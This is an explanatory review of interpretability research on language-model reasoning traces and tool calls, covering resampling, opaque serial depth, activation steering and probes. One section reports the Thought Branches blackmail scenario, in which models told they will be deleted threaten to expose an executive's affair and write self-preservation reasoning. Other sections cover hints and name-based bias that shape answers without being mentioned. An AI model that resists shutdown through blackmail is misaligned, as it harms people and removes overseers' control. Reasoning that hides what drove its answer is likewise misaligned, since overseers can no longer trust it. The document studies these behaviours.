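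The choice of boundary also affects how much the question seems to matter. Suppose the analyst changes 24 to 25 in the question. If the analyst treats the reasoning as an input and holds it fixed, a pass that only copies will still give 408, so the question appears to have almost no influence. If the analyst treats the reasoning as part of the computation and lets the model write it again, the answer becomes 425.

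### Why long computations have to pass through text

Within one forward pass, information can't return from a late layer to an early one. It can get back only through a sampled token, which the next pass takes as input. If a calculation needs more consecutive steps than one pass can perform, the model must therefore put some of the intermediate results into the text.

Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) quantify this limit in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*. They break a network down into simple operations, such as adding two numbers, and find the longest chain in which each operation needs the result of the one before. Operations that can run in parallel count as one step, so adding up eight numbers takes three steps, with four additions in the first, two in the second and one in the third. The opaque serial depth is the length of the longest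 such chain between points that a person can read, such as tokens.

Finding the shortest chain that would do the same job as a real network is usually intractable, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated upper bounds for Google's Gemma 3 models. For the smallest model, with a text of T tokens, the bound is

depth ≤ 4370 + 8 log₂ T

or 4,490 steps at the maximum length. For the largest it is 11,662. Doubling the length of the text adds only 8 steps to a pass of the smallest model, because attention combines the tokens largely in parallel. Writing 200 tokens of reasoning, on the other hand, links 200 passes, for which the bounds add up to almost 900,000 steps. The opaque serial depth stays that of a single pass, because a readable token lies between each pass and the next.

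Several thousand steps are far more than 17 × 24 requires, and many models can presumably answer it without writing anything first. A network may also have learned to use only a small part of its available depth. The limit on depth therefore shows that some written reasoning must be part of the computation when a problem requires enough steps, but it doesn't show that any particular sentence is part of it.

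*State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) describes reasoning tokens as the state of a computation, meaning whatever the next step needs to continue. A state can be incomplete, and different computations can lead to the same one. The network might have produced "340 + 68 = 408" by adding digit by digit or by a rougher method that happened to work, and the text would be identical. Whether the text influences the answer is therefore separate from whether it is faithful (correctly reports what determined the answer).

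### Removing a sentence and letting the model continue

Researchers can measure a sentence's influence by resampling, which means cutting the reasoning off just before that sentence and letting the model continue from there many times. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) applies resampling to a test scenario in which a model handles a company's email. The model learns from the emails that the company will delete it at five o'clock and that the executive in charge of the deletion is having an affair. Some models respond by threatening to expose him.

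Macar and colleagues tested four models: two Qwen models, a Nemotron model based on Llama, and DeepSeek-R1. From each they collected 20 chains of thought that ended in blackmail, and they generated 100 rollouts for each sentence at a temperature of 0.7. A further language model sorted the responses into six categories, from accepting the deletion to explicit blackmail. The importance of sentence S_i is

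importance(S_i) = D( p(A′ | T_i ≉ S_i) ‖ p(A) )

where A is the category of the response when the sentence stays, T_i is the sentence that the model writes in its place, and A′ is the category of the response that follows. D is the KL divergence. The sign ≉ means that the two sentences differ in meaning. In practice, the cosine similarity between numerical representations of the sentences had to be below the median.

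This measure misses steps that the model restates later. In an invented example, the shop's agent writes "It arrived damaged, so the 30-day rule applies" while reasoning about the cracked kettle. An analyst generates 100 rollouts that keep this sentence and another 100 that start just before it.

| Rollouts | Number | Refunds |
|---|---|---|
| Original sentence kept | 100 | 90 |
| Replaced by a sentence with the same meaning | 40 | Not counted |
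| Replaced by a different sentence, but the point returns later | 45 | 42 |
| Replaced by a different sentence, and the point never returns | 15 | 3 |

Of the 60 rollouts that begin with a different sentence, 45 end in a refund. The refund rate has fallen from 90 to 75 per cent, so the importance is

0.75 ln(0.75 / 0.90) + 0.25 ln(0.25 / 0.10) ≈ 0.09

But in most of these rollouts the model found its way back to the rule. In the 15 where it didn't, the refund rate is 20 per cent, and the same formula gives 1.36. Macar and colleagues call this second quantity counterfactual++ importance:

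importance++(S_i) = D( p(A′ | T_j ≉ S_i for all j ≥ i) ‖ p(A) )

The measure requires the content to be absent from the whole continuation. It can therefore overstate a sentence's effect, because the 15 rollouts that meet this requirement may differ from the other 45 in more than the missing point. For example, a rollout that was heading for a refusal for some other reason would have been less likely to mention the refund rule.

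Resilience is the number of times a sentence's content reappears after resampling. The procedure resamples from the sentence and searches the new text for the closest match in meaning. If the similarity exceeds a threshold, it resamples from the matching sentence and searches again. It stops when it finds no match or reaches a set maximum. Suppose the agent restates the 30-day rule two sentences later after the first resampling, in its closing summary after the second, and not at all after the third. The resilience is then 2.

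In the blackmail scenario, sentences about self-preservation, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", had the lowest resilience in all four models, disappearing after about one to four rounds. Their importance++ was only about 0.001 to 0.003. For a choice between two outcomes, a divergence of 0.003 is roughly the difference between probabilities of 50 and 54 per cent. Sentences that made a plan scored higher. The simpler importance measure, which doesn't account for restated content, had shown little difference between the types of sentence.

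Macar and colleagues suggest that the self-preservation sentences work more like rationalisations than causes. They call this a null finding and don't claim it settles whether self-preservation plays a part. The emails about the deletion were in the prompt throughout, so the network could have responded to the threat without writing about survival.

### Edits the model might have written itself

Resampling produces on-policy edits, meaning text that the model could plausibly have written at that point. A sentence written by a researcher, or taken from another model or context, is usually off-policy. Macar and colleagues compared the two by inserting sentences, such as expressions of doubt or ethical concern, into reasoning about blackmail and whistleblowing. For the on-policy version, they resampled at the chosen position and kept sentences with the intended meaning. The off-policy sentences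 mostly had effects near zero, while some on-policy ones eliminated the blackmail or whistleblowing.

Handwritten sentences may have less effect partly because models ignore sentences that don't fit. After the handwritten sentence "Actually, I'm not sure about this", one model kept discussing the executive's keycard. In another run, the model had considered getting his passcode through his lover. After the resampled sentence "However, that's speculative", it turned to a different plan. But the resampled sentence also objects to something specific, which the handwritten one doesn't, so part of the advantage of on-policy sentences may come from being more specific.

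The advantage also varied between tasks. In reasoning about blackmail, 11 per cent of resampled sentences and 25 per cent of handwritten ones had no visible effect on the text immediately after the insertion. On mathematics problems the order was reversed, with 32 per cent for resampled sentences and 9 per cent for handwritten ones. Macar and colleagues suggest that mathematical corrections depend less on context.

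Off-policy edits can still test whether later passes use a specific part of the written reasoning. If we change 340 to 350 in the multiplication and the later passes use that number, the answer becomes 418. Resampling can't easily test this, because the model rarely makes that mistake and so would hardly ever write 350. It can show which differences between the texts the model actually writes lead to different answers.

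### Hints that the reasoning never mentions

Written reasoning can also transmit an influence that it doesn't mention. Macar and colleagues gave a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 multiple-choice questions, with and without a hint toward a wrong answer, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)." They selected 40 questions on which the hint raised the probability of the hinted answer by at least 10 percentage points. For each, they picked one chain of thought that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint.

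They then removed the hint from the prompt, inserted the first sentence of the hinted reasoning, and sampled 100 continuations. They repeated this with the first two sentences, the first three, and so on. This works like activation patching, with text in place of activations. The share of hinted answers generally rose gradually as they inserted more sentences, and no single sentence caused most of the effect. Macar and colleagues describe the reasoning as nudged, meaning that the hint biases many small choices about what to recall and when to reconsider.

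Some of this rise would probably have occurred without any hint, because the researchers had chosen texts that ended in the hinted answer, and giving a model more of such a text should make it more likely to reach the same ending. The full set of texts provides better evidence that the hint changed the reasoning, since the token "Wait" appeared 30 per cent less often when there was a hint.

A second experiment had the model Qwen3-8B decide whether to interview job applicants whose résumés differed only in the name, which suggested the applicant's gender and ethnicity. Differences in the kinds of sentence in the model's reasoning accounted for an average of 77.5 per cent of the gap in decisions between applicants with stereotypically Black female names and those with stereotypically White male names. This estimate comes from a regression, not from resampling, and the mediation was statistically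 significant for five of eight résumés. The result suggests that most of the bias passed through the written text, although models almost never mention such biases in their reasoning.

### Finding turning points in one text

Resampling explains an outcome by comparing it with texts that the model didn't write. Chang (2026), in *Directional Reasoning Trajectory Change (DRTC)*, keeps to the single text that it did write. The method first looks for pivots, points where the continuation was uncertain or the predictions were shifting. Each token position t gets the score

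H_t + (1 − m_t) + 0.5 S_t

where H_t is the entropy of the next-token distribution (how widely it spreads probability), m_t is the gap between the two highest probabilities, and S_t measures how much the average predictions differ between the five tokens before t and the five after. The method selects the eight highest-scoring positions that are at least four tokens apart.

It then divides the reasoning into chunks of 16 tokens and tests each earlier chunk at each pivot. For a test, it blocks attention from the pivot to the chunk in every layer and head, and records how the next-token predictions change. The text stays the same. Let s_k be the list of log-probabilities at pivot k, s_k^(−i) the same list with chunk i blocked, and g the direction from the first pivot's list to the last one's, scaled to length 1. The chunk's effect at that pivot and its total score are

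δ_{k,i} = (s_k − s_k^(−i)) · g

DRTC(i) = Σ_k u_k w_{k,i} δ_{k,i}

The weight u_k is larger for pivots with higher scores, and w_{k,i} is smaller for chunks that do little to support the top-ranked token. A positive total means the chunk pushed the predictions in the direction the whole run took.

On 24 mathematics problems and four small models, the top 5 per cent of chunks accounted for about 23 to 28 per cent of the total influence. On 500 further problems with one model, Chang also compared blocking the spans of text that the method associated with pivots against blocking random spans of the same length. Blocking the associated spans had the larger effect in 355 cases.

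But the ranking of chunks depends heavily on the number of pivots. With four pivots instead of eight, its correlation with the original ranking was only 0.34. Blocking attention from the pivot to a chunk also doesn't remove information from that chunk that other tokens already carry. And because the search favours points where the model's next token is uncertain, it can miss steps that the answer depends on but that the model predicts with high probability. In the multiplication, a pivot might fall where the model splits 24 into 20 and 4. It would probably not fall on 340, which is almost certain once "17 × 20 =" is in place. DRTC can identify what influenced the predictions at a pivot, but without resampling it can't show how the reasoning would have continued from a different choice there.

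### Right answers after invalid steps

If written reasoning reliably recorded how a model reached its answer, correct answers should usually follow valid reasoning. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues tested this in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026), using computer-generated arithmetic problems in which a program can check every step. They trained small models (124 million parameters) only on valid solutions to problems with up to 15 operations. The reasoning was invalid for 0.5 per cent of correct answers on problems with 15 operations, and for 31.6 per cent (750 of 2,376) on problems with 23.

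Just over half of the 750 texts that failed had passed every check of format and arithmetic, so a reader who checked only the sums would have missed them. They failed only when the program compared them with the problem, mostly because a step used the wrong quantity. Some of these errors were harmless because the wrong quantity had the same value as the right one, but the program still counted the step as invalid. Almost all the other failures were texts that the program couldn't parse.

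Experiments that changed the training texts gave further evidence that written reasoning can be useful without being valid. Puduppully and colleagues scrambled the tokens in roughly the first 30 per cent of each solution's sentences. The resulting model never wrote valid reasoning, but it solved 75 per cent of problems with 15 operations, while a model trained to answer without any reasoning solved 25 per cent. The partly scrambled text evidently helped the computation. Within the training range, another model trained on solutions to unrelated problems answered 82 per cent of problems correctly, but the model without reasoning answered 88 per cent, so the unrelated text doesn't seem to have helped.

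These results make a correct answer weaker evidence of a correct explanation, particularly on problems harder than those in training. Resampling is unaffected, because it measures a sentence's effect whether or not the sentence is true. Puduppully and colleagues didn't measure faithfulness, and they warn against applying results from small synthetic models directly to leading ones.

### Steps that look important

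Readers may also misjudge which sentences matter. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a geometry problem. The model wrote that it might have made an error in the problem setup, which did not change its chance of reaching its eventual answer. When it later wrote that the error might be in the coordinates of point A, that chance rose from about 52 to 94 per cent.

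They measure a step's importance by its advantage, a term from reinforcement learning:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

V(s) is the probability that the model reaches its original answer when it continues from the text s, and Q(s, a) is that probability after adding step a. Unlike KL divergence, advantage can be positive or negative, so it shows whether a step moved the model towards that answer or away from it. Advantage tracks only one answer, whereas Gonzàlez I Català, Bibiane-Schönlieb and colleagues (2026), in *Answer-Distribution Trajectories*, track the probabilities of all the answers as the reasoning grows. In one case, the most likely answer changed from 12 to 18. Entropy alone could miss such a switch, because it is the same whether the probabilities are 80 and 20 per cent or 20 and 80.

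Du and colleagues used 50 rollouts at each step of small Qwen models' mathematical reasoning to estimate how much the step changed the probability of a correct final answer. They called a step consequential if the change was more than 10 percentage points. For the smallest model, with its thinking mode off, about 2 per cent of steps were consequential. They then asked other language models to pick out these steps from the text. On a standard measure of finding rare items, the best untrained judge scored about a ninth of what the noise in the estimates would have allowed. Judges trained for the task scored 0.28 to 0.30 when the final answer was wrong, out of an achievable 0.6 or so, but only 0.07 to 0.10 when it was right. All the judges were language models, so the experiment doesn't show how well people would do.

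A step with no advantage can still be necessary. If the model writes "17 × 20 = 340" in almost every rollout, the chance of answering 408 is the same just before the step as after it, so the advantage is zero. Changing the number to 350 could still change the answer. Du and colleagues make the same point about a step that computes part of a logical expression. The step can be logically required but have zero advantage, because the model would have reached the right answer from any point.

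This matters for their conclusion that, with thinking mode on, the model has effectively solved more problems before it begins to write. They base this on a rise from 24 to 61 per cent in the share of responses in which the correct answer was likely from the first step. But they measure that probability with rollouts that include the reasoning still to come. The result therefore shows that the model will reliably solve the problem, but it may do so only by writing out the reasoning.

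The effect of a hint also depends on whether it stays in the prompt. Du and colleagues gave a model moral dilemmas, and 58 per cent of its responses contained a consequential step. This fell to 15 per cent when they added a cue such as an expert's opinion, because the cue often settled the answer in advance. Macar and colleagues removed the hint before measuring, and found that the sentences written under it moved the answer step by step. The models and tasks differ, but the results are compatible, because the sentences can add little to a nearly certain answer while the hint is in the prompt, but are the only way it can influence the answer after it is removed.

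### Whether a fresh start would do as well

A sudden rise in the success rate can look like a breakthrough, a moment when earlier reasoning unlocks the solution. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, points out a simpler explanation. Experiments of this kind usually limit the length of each continuation, so the success rate may rise just because the remaining work now fits within the limit. He therefore compared continuing a text with starting again on the same total number of tokens:

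advantage(t) = p(t; B) − R(t + B)

The first term is the success rate of attempts that continue from the first t tokens of reasoning, with B = 1,024 more tokens to reason. The second is the success rate of attempts that start over with t + B tokens. After 3,000 tokens of reasoning, for example, the fair comparison is a new attempt with 4,024 tokens.

Bulut tested two small models on 89 mathematics problems, giving 178 pairs of model and problem, and looked for pairs in which the existing text was hard to replace. To qualify, continuations had to reach a 75 per cent success rate after the first 16 tokens and hold it at the next point tested. They also had to beat fresh attempts on the same budget by at least 50 percentage points, and fresh attempts with 4,096 tokens had to succeed less than 75 per cent of the time. Only one pair met all these conditions. Bulut classified 84 pairs as unsolved,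 and these could hardly have shown the effect, but even without them the rate is only one in 94.

Existing reasoning still helped. In 13 cases, a model's success late in a long text allowed a closer comparison between continuing the text and starting again. In the nine cases with exactly matched token budgets, continuing always did better, by a median of 31 percentage points. Given more tokens, up to 8,192, fresh attempts reached the 75 per cent success threshold in 11 of the 13 cases. Bulut concludes that written reasoning mostly saves computation and rarely makes an otherwise unreachable solution reachable. Whether this holds for larger models is unknown.

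The result is a good reason to distrust claims about breakthroughs when those claims lack a fresh-start comparison. It is less relevant to why a particular run produced its answer. Another run might compute 17 × 25 = 425 and subtract 17, which also gives 408, but the first run's answer still came from 340 and 68. Resampling can identify which parts of that run's text changed what followed.

### Reasoning in activations

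The methods so far need text between the question and the answer, but some experimental designs can reason without it. COCONUT, a 2024 design, feeds the network's final activations back in as the next input instead of a sampled token. If these activations don't count as readable, feeding them back a hundred times creates one unbroken chain of opaque computation. In a network the size of the smallest Gemma 3 model, this would raise the bound on opaque serial depth from about 4,500 steps to several hundred thousand.

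If such a model worked out 17 × 24, the transcript might contain only the question and 408, with no sentence of reasoning to remove. Resampling would also be of little use, because feeding activations back involves no random draw. Every rollout from the same prompt would have the same intermediate values, apart from rounding, and could differ only in the answer's text. An analyst could still patch in an activation from a run on 17 × 25, but there would be no equivalent of an on-policy replacement, because the model has no distribution of alternatives at that point. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that such activations might be readable if converted into the tokens they most resemble, but leave open whether this would make them interpretable.

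Other designs fall between the two. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) proposes a rule for when an intermediate step counts as readable. A step qualifies only if the model learned to produce it by imitating material that people understand, the model's vocabulary has not grown beyond that material, and developers have not modified the model to treat the tokens as another kind of data. A design that adds new tokens with no human meaning fails this test, although an analyst could still resample those tokens.

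By design, the rule doesn't count ordinary reinforcement learning, even if that training makes the text hard to follow. A model can therefore have a low depth by this measure and still write reasoning that nobody understands, so Sheffield and colleagues also recommend testing readability directly. They find that depth has grown slowly across models with public weights. They also quote OpenAI's chief scientist, who said that the depth of the company's current leading models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Outsiders can't check that figure without details of the architecture.

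Another design, the full-bandwidth transformer, writes ordinary text and also passes activations from each token to the next. An analyst could still resample the text from any sentence. But if the model wrote "17 × 20 = 340", the activations could also carry 340 forward through as many passes as the calculation needed. Removing the equation from the text might then have no effect on the answer, even though the model had relied on that step.

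## What can be seen inside a model when it calls a tool?

The shop's agent refunds the kettle by writing a short text that the harness executes. That text commits the agent to calling a tool, to choosing the refund tool, and to refunding £40. The model writes these parts one after another, so an analyst has to look for them at different tokens.

| Part of the call | Position whose logits determine it | What an analyst can compare there |
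|---|---|---|
| Whether to call | The token before the reply or call begins | The logit of the token that opens a call and those of ordinary words |
| Which tool | The token before the tool's name | The logits of the first tokens of the available names |
| Which arguments | The token before each token of the arguments | The logits of possible values |

Activations can carry information about a part of a tool call before the model reaches it, and the harness affects which part comes next. Some models open a call with a special token, so if they call a tool without reasoning first, their output at the last prompt token determines whether they make a call. But if an experimenter writes the opening of the call into the prompt, up to the tool's name, the output at the last prompt token determines which tool the model names. Two studies that report results "at the last prompt token" can therefore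 be measuring different parts of a call.

### Needing a tool and calling one

Needing a tool and calling one are different things, and a probe can detect either. In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) had six models attempt tasks without tools. If a model failed a task, they labelled that task as needing a tool for that model. They trained a probe to predict this label from the activations at the last prompt token, and its AUC (area under the curve) was between 0.89 and 0.96. AUC is the probability that the probe scores a random task that needs a tool higher than a random task that doesn't, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

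The word "know" in the title may be too strong. A model is likely to fail without a calculator when a question contains long numbers, so a probe could score well just by detecting long numbers. The AUC stayed between 0.83 and 0.96 within each of three difficulty levels, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't exclude it.

The information also didn't guarantee the right action. When Sun and colleagues told Llama-3.3-70B to reason about whether it needed a tool before acting, its accuracy fell from 83.1 to 47.9 per cent. It wrote that it would call a tool but never produced a valid call.

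*Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (Cheng, Fan and colleagues, 2026) measured this mismatch in four models. A tool counted as necessary if the model failed at least once in ten attempts without it. On arithmetic problems, the models' decisions about whether to call a tool disagreed with this label in 26.5 to 54.0 per cent of cases. Qwen3-8B called a calculator unnecessarily on 38.2 per cent of the problems, while Llama-3.2-3B failed to call one it needed on 39.0 per cent.

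Cheng and colleagues trained one probe to detect whether a model needs a tool and another to detect whether it calls one. In the late layers, at the last prompt token, the two probes' directions were nearly at right angles, so moving the activations along one would hardly change the other's reading. They conclude that most mismatches arise in the step from recognising a need to acting on it. The angle supports this only modestly, because two arbitrary directions in a space of several thousand dimensions are usually close to perpendicular. Still, an analyst who wants to predict Monday's refund call shouldn't rely on a probe trained to detect whether the agent needs a tool.

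### Finding the tool-call vector

In *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, Gong, Han and colleagues (2026) looked for a single word that would change whether a model calls a tool, because agents' prompts are long and many parts of them could affect the decision. In one pair of prompts, the user asks the model to "save" or to "explore" the body of a function, and the only available tool writes files. The model calls the tool when asked to "save" and gives an ordinary reply when asked to "explore". The researchers call verbs like "save" execution verbs and verbs like "explore" analysis verbs.

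They built 500 such pairs for each of seven models: three sizes of Qwen3, two of Qwen3.5, Mistral-Small-3.2-24B and Granite-3.3-8B. They used 300 pairs to find the mechanism and 200 to test it. They did most of the detailed work on Qwen3-8B, with its reasoning mode off so that its first token shows whether it calls a tool.

They first used activation patching, copying activations from the execution prompt into the run on the analysis prompt. In early layers, the copy had to be at the verb to have an effect. In later layers, it had to be at the last token of the prompt. Copying the activation there at layer 24 of 36 produced a call on every test prompt. The researchers then averaged the difference between the two activations over the 300 pairs:

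μ = (1/300) Σ_i (h_i^execution − h_i^analysis)

This average is the tool-call vector. Adding it at layer 24 raised the share of analysis prompts that led to a call from 0 to 100 per cent, and subtracting it from execution prompts lowered the share from 100 per cent to 0. Before these changes, the average logit of the call token was 25.11 for analysis prompts and 32.28 for execution prompts, a gap of 7.17. Adding the vector raised the lower figure to 32.50, which covers

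(32.50 − 25.11) / 7.17 ≈ 1.03

of the gap. Subtracting it from the execution prompts covered 1.04 of the gap in the other direction.

These scores are near perfect partly because the researchers kept only pairs in which the verb changed the behaviour, so tests on other prompts are more informative. After the researchers adjusted its length, the same vector switched calls on and off in every test prompt for web search, database queries and email. They also applied it, without adjustment, to simulated customer-service conversations with 16 to 43 tools. It prevented 36.7 per cent of the calls that Qwen3-8B would have made, and produced calls in 70.0 per cent of the turns in which the model would have replied with text. A random vector of the same length changed at most 1.5 per cent.

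In the other six models, copying the full activation restored the call on 93.5 to 100 per cent of analysis prompts. Their vectors worked less evenly in conversations. Qwen3.5-4B's vector prevented 88.4 per cent of calls but produced calls in only 7.5 per cent of text turns, so a vector that can stop a model from calling tools may not be able to make it call them.

### What suppression means

The vector is a difference between two kinds of prompt, so it can't show whether execution verbs push the model towards calling a tool or analysis verbs push it away. Gong and colleagues therefore used neutral verbs such as "consider" and "handle" as a baseline, and removed parts of the prompt to see where the tendency to call a tool came from.

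| Parts of the prompt around the request | Probability of a call, neutral verb | Probability of a call, analysis verb |
|---|---|---|
| Role instructions, tool description and call format | 0.85 | 0.004 |
| Role instructions and call format | 0.95 | 0.41 |
| Call format only | 1.00 | 0.995 |
| Role instructions and tool description | Below 0.000001 | Below 0.000001 |

With the full prompt, the model usually calls the tool even when the verb is neutral. Analysis verbs reduce this tendency, an effect Gong and colleagues call suppression. The tendency comes mainly from the harness's instructions on how to format a call.

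Whether a verb leads to a tool call also depends on the tools the harness offers. Given "review", the model called the tool in 4 per cent of cases when the tool wrote files, and in 100 per cent when the tool submitted reviews. "Review" therefore counts as an analysis verb only with some sets of tools.

To find where the network suppresses tool calls, Gong and colleagues used transcoders to decompose the small networks (MLPs) in layers 20 to 23 into features. Features that were more active on analysis prompts contributed about twice as much to the difference along the vector as those that were more active on execution prompts. The analysis features also contributed more in the other six models. Disabling five suppressing features, out of 655,360, raised the share of analysis prompts that led to a tool call from 3.0 to 25.5 per cent, while disabling random suppressing features in the same layers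 had almost no effect. But the five features accounted for only about 9 per cent of the difference along the vector, so most of the suppression must come from elsewhere.

### Information, control and output

Gong and colleagues also distinguish three things that an analyst could mistake for one another: information about the request, control of the call, and support for the text that opens the call. In Qwen3-8B, each becomes prominent at a different depth.

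| What the analyst measures | Method | Result in Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Information about the request | A probe that separates execution from analysis prompts | AUC above 0.9 from layer 1 |
| Control of the call | Adding or subtracting the vector | Complete in both directions from layer 24 |
| Support for the output text | The preference for the call token, read from intermediate activations | A clear difference from layer 27 |
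| Support for the output text | Each MLP's direct contribution to the call token's logit | Largest differences in layers 33 to 35 |

The probe shows that activations at layer 1 differ between the two kinds of verb, but it doesn't show that the model decides there. Direct contributions to the output, taken alone, would suggest that the decision happens near the end. The interventions at layer 24 show that the network has by then formed a state that later layers turn into a call or a reply. The order varies between models. In Granite, the preference for the call token is visible at layer 16, well before layer 35, where the researchers intervened.

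The computation that produces this compact vector is not itself compact. Gong and colleagues reproduced the full difference in call score by copying in the outputs of 18 components in Qwen3-8B, but random sets of the same size recovered about 98 per cent, so the result hardly singles out those 18. In a separate search, even a circuit with 100,000 connections recovered only 81 per cent of the score. The vector gives an analyst a place to intervene, but it does not identify a small group of parts that makes the decision.

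### Which tool, and with which arguments

Gong and colleagues didn't test whether a model picks the right tool or fills in valid arguments. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, studied the choice of tool. They averaged the activations at the last prompt token over two or three example requests for each tool, which gave them one vector per tool. To steer a model from tool a to tool b, they added

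α (h_b − h_a)

to the activation, where h_a and h_b are the two tools' vectors and α sets the strength. Their main test used a list of 15 invented tools and eight models with 4 to 27 billion parameters. Steering at the last layer made the model name the target tool in 56 to 78 per cent of pairs, compared with at most 1 per cent without steering.

The names of the tools limited this result. A change to the last layer at one position affects only the next token, and four of the tools had names starting with "get", such as get_weather and get_news. Steering from get_weather to get_news therefore promotes "get", which the model was about to write anyway, and the model then completes the original name. The 15 tools form 15 × 14 = 210 ordered pairs. The 12 pairs within the "get" group can't switch, and each of the other 11 tools can switch to only one of the four, which rules out another 33. That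 leaves 165 possible switches, and the three best models each made between 161 and 163 of them. A shop with tools named refund_order and refund_delivery would face the same limit.

Steering at the last layer could work just by raising the score of the target tool's name. Wu and colleagues tested this with a direction built only from the weights that produce the names' logits, and at the last layer it worked at least as well as the tool vectors. But in the middle layers of three models, the tool vectors switched more calls. When they removed the part of the tool vectors that aligned with those weights, 92 to 100 per cent of the switches remained. So the vectors capture some of the choice before it becomes a preference for a particular word.

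Reading the tool from a model's activations is limited evidence that the model has chosen it. On one benchmark, a separate text encoder that saw only the user's request identified the right tool about as well as reading the activations did. So a probe that predicts a refund call might be detecting only that the customer complained about a cracked kettle.

A model writes a tool's arguments after its name, and they may depend mainly on that name. When Wu and colleagues steered Gemma 3 4B towards a search tool for a question about the weather in Tokyo, the model changed the argument from "Tokyo" to "weather in Tokyo". But models made similar changes when the researchers instead wrote the new tool's name into the text. Attempts to directly steer an argument's value failed.

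An analyst can also wait until the model has written the arguments. Healy, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Representations as Indicators of Hallucinations in Agent Tool Selection*, took activations from the first token of the function's name and from the closing bracket, and averaged the activations across the arguments in between. A small classifier used these to detect wrong calls in three models with 73 to 86 per cent accuracy. Sampling several calls and comparing them was more accurate, at 93 to 95 per cent, but needs extra runs. The classifier labels only the whole call, so it can't show whether the tool or an argument is wrong. Still, a harness could use it to stop a suspicious refund just before payment.

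### A web agent that names missing elements

The experiments so far mostly used controlled prompts. In *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026) applied similar methods to an agent on live websites. At each step, the harness gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct a task, a simplified description of the page, up to three earlier steps and a list of available actions. The model had to write a one-sentence thought and then an action from the list. In 300 episodes it took 2,071 actions, and 32.6 per cent of them weren't on the list.

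Aghzal and colleagues call these actions hallucinations. In one case, the agent had to find a 2022 Tesla Model 3 on a car dealer's site. It tried to type into a search box that wasn't on the list, although the list included a "Shop" link it could have clicked. Many hallucinated actions referred to elements such as "Search", "Explore" or "Find", which would suit the task on many other websites.

The researchers trained probes to predict hallucinations at three positions: the end of the prompt, the start of the selector (the field that identifies the page element) and the start of the selector's value. They kept each episode's actions together when splitting the data, so no probe was tested on an episode it had seen in training. At the end of the prompt, the best test AUC was 0.80, at layer 18 of 28. This means the probe would score a randomly chosen hallucinated action higher than a randomly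 chosen valid one about 80 per cent of the time. The share of actions it classifies correctly is a separate measure that depends on the cut-off score.

Aghzal and colleagues infer that the hallucination is already determined before the model writes anything. But the probe might instead be detecting situations where hallucination is likely, such as a task that calls for a search on a page without a search box. Steering is a better test. They added the probe's direction, pointing towards valid actions, to the activations and counted how many hallucinated actions became valid and how many valid ones became hallucinated.

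| Position and layer | Strength | Hallucinated actions fixed | Valid actions broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of prompt, layer 18 | 40 | 41.5% | 10.8% |
| Start of selector, layer 17 | 20 | 75.6% | 3.1% |
| Start of selector, layer 17 | 40 | 85.4% | 7.0% |
| Start of selector, layer 17 | 80 | 0% | 96.9% |
| Start of selector's value, layer 18 | 40 | 46.3% | 19.4% |

Steering worked best at the start of the selector, after the model had written its thought. Steering at the end of the prompt fixed about half as many hallucinated actions, so the activations there have some influence, but much of the outcome could still change later. The percentages are consistent with a test on only 41 hallucinated actions, since 35 out of 41 is 85.4 per cent. An action also counts as "fixed" if it is on the list, even if it does nothing to help find the car.

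### Looking for the parts responsible

Aghzal and colleagues had less success finding which components cause the hallucinations. They amplified the output of each layer's MLP tenfold and added noise to individual attention heads. Some of these changes made valid actions invalid, but mostly because the model produced garbled text instead of a plausible request for a missing search box. The best of many combined interventions tripled the output of all the attention heads in layer 22 and halved that of the MLPs in layers 22 to 24. It fixed 8.9 per cent of hallucinated actions and broke 2.4 per cent of valid ones.

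They also used activation patching to find which part of the input mattered when the model wrote "Search" as the start of a selector's value. They added noise to one part of the prompt or reply, then restored the original activations at one layer and position at a time. The probability of "Search" was 0.325 with noise on the action list, but still about 0.67 or 0.68 with noise on the task description or the start of the selector. Restoring activations raised the probability by up to 0.36 when the noise was on the action list, compared with less than 0.02 for the other two parts.

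The list therefore affects the choice, but the test doesn't show what in the list leads the model to write "Search". The largest recovery was at the last layer, where the network has almost nothing left to compute, so we learn little from that recovery about how the model uses the list. The result may also be partly due to the side effects of noise that Zhang and Nanda suspected.

The action list also matters more in some steps than in others. In about half of the valid steps, the agent had already used the same selector value earlier. Adding noise to the action list in those steps usually didn't change the agent's choice, because it could copy the value from the record of earlier steps. The refund example has the same problem, because the rule appears in both the shop's policy and the agent's note.

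The sparse autoencoder features that best separated hallucinated from valid actions mostly promoted tokens unrelated to the failure. Aghzal and colleagues suggest that an autoencoder trained on ordinary text may lack features for concepts that arise when an agent interacts with websites.

All this evidence comes from one small model and one kind of failure. Even in this narrow case, the researchers did not find the full mechanism that produces the hallucinations, though they could predict many of them and correct most of those they tested.

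### The model, or the model in its harness?

Aghzal and colleagues repeated the same 300 tasks but replaced the JSON action list, which has named fields, with a numbered list in markdown. The probes trained on the JSON prompts became substantially less accurate. Steering at the start of the selector with the original vector, at a strength of 40, now fixed 58.1 per cent of hallucinated actions instead of 85.4 per cent, and still broke 7.0 per cent of valid ones. The 58.1 per cent figure is consistent with a sample of 31 hallucinated actions, compared with 41 for the JSON format. With samples this small, the true drop could plausibly be anywhere between about 7 and 48 percentage points.

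They conclude that the probe's direction mixes information about hallucination with information about format. If so, the probe has found a property of the model and its harness combined. But the direction still fixed more than half of the hallucinated actions in the new format, so it may also capture something the two formats share.

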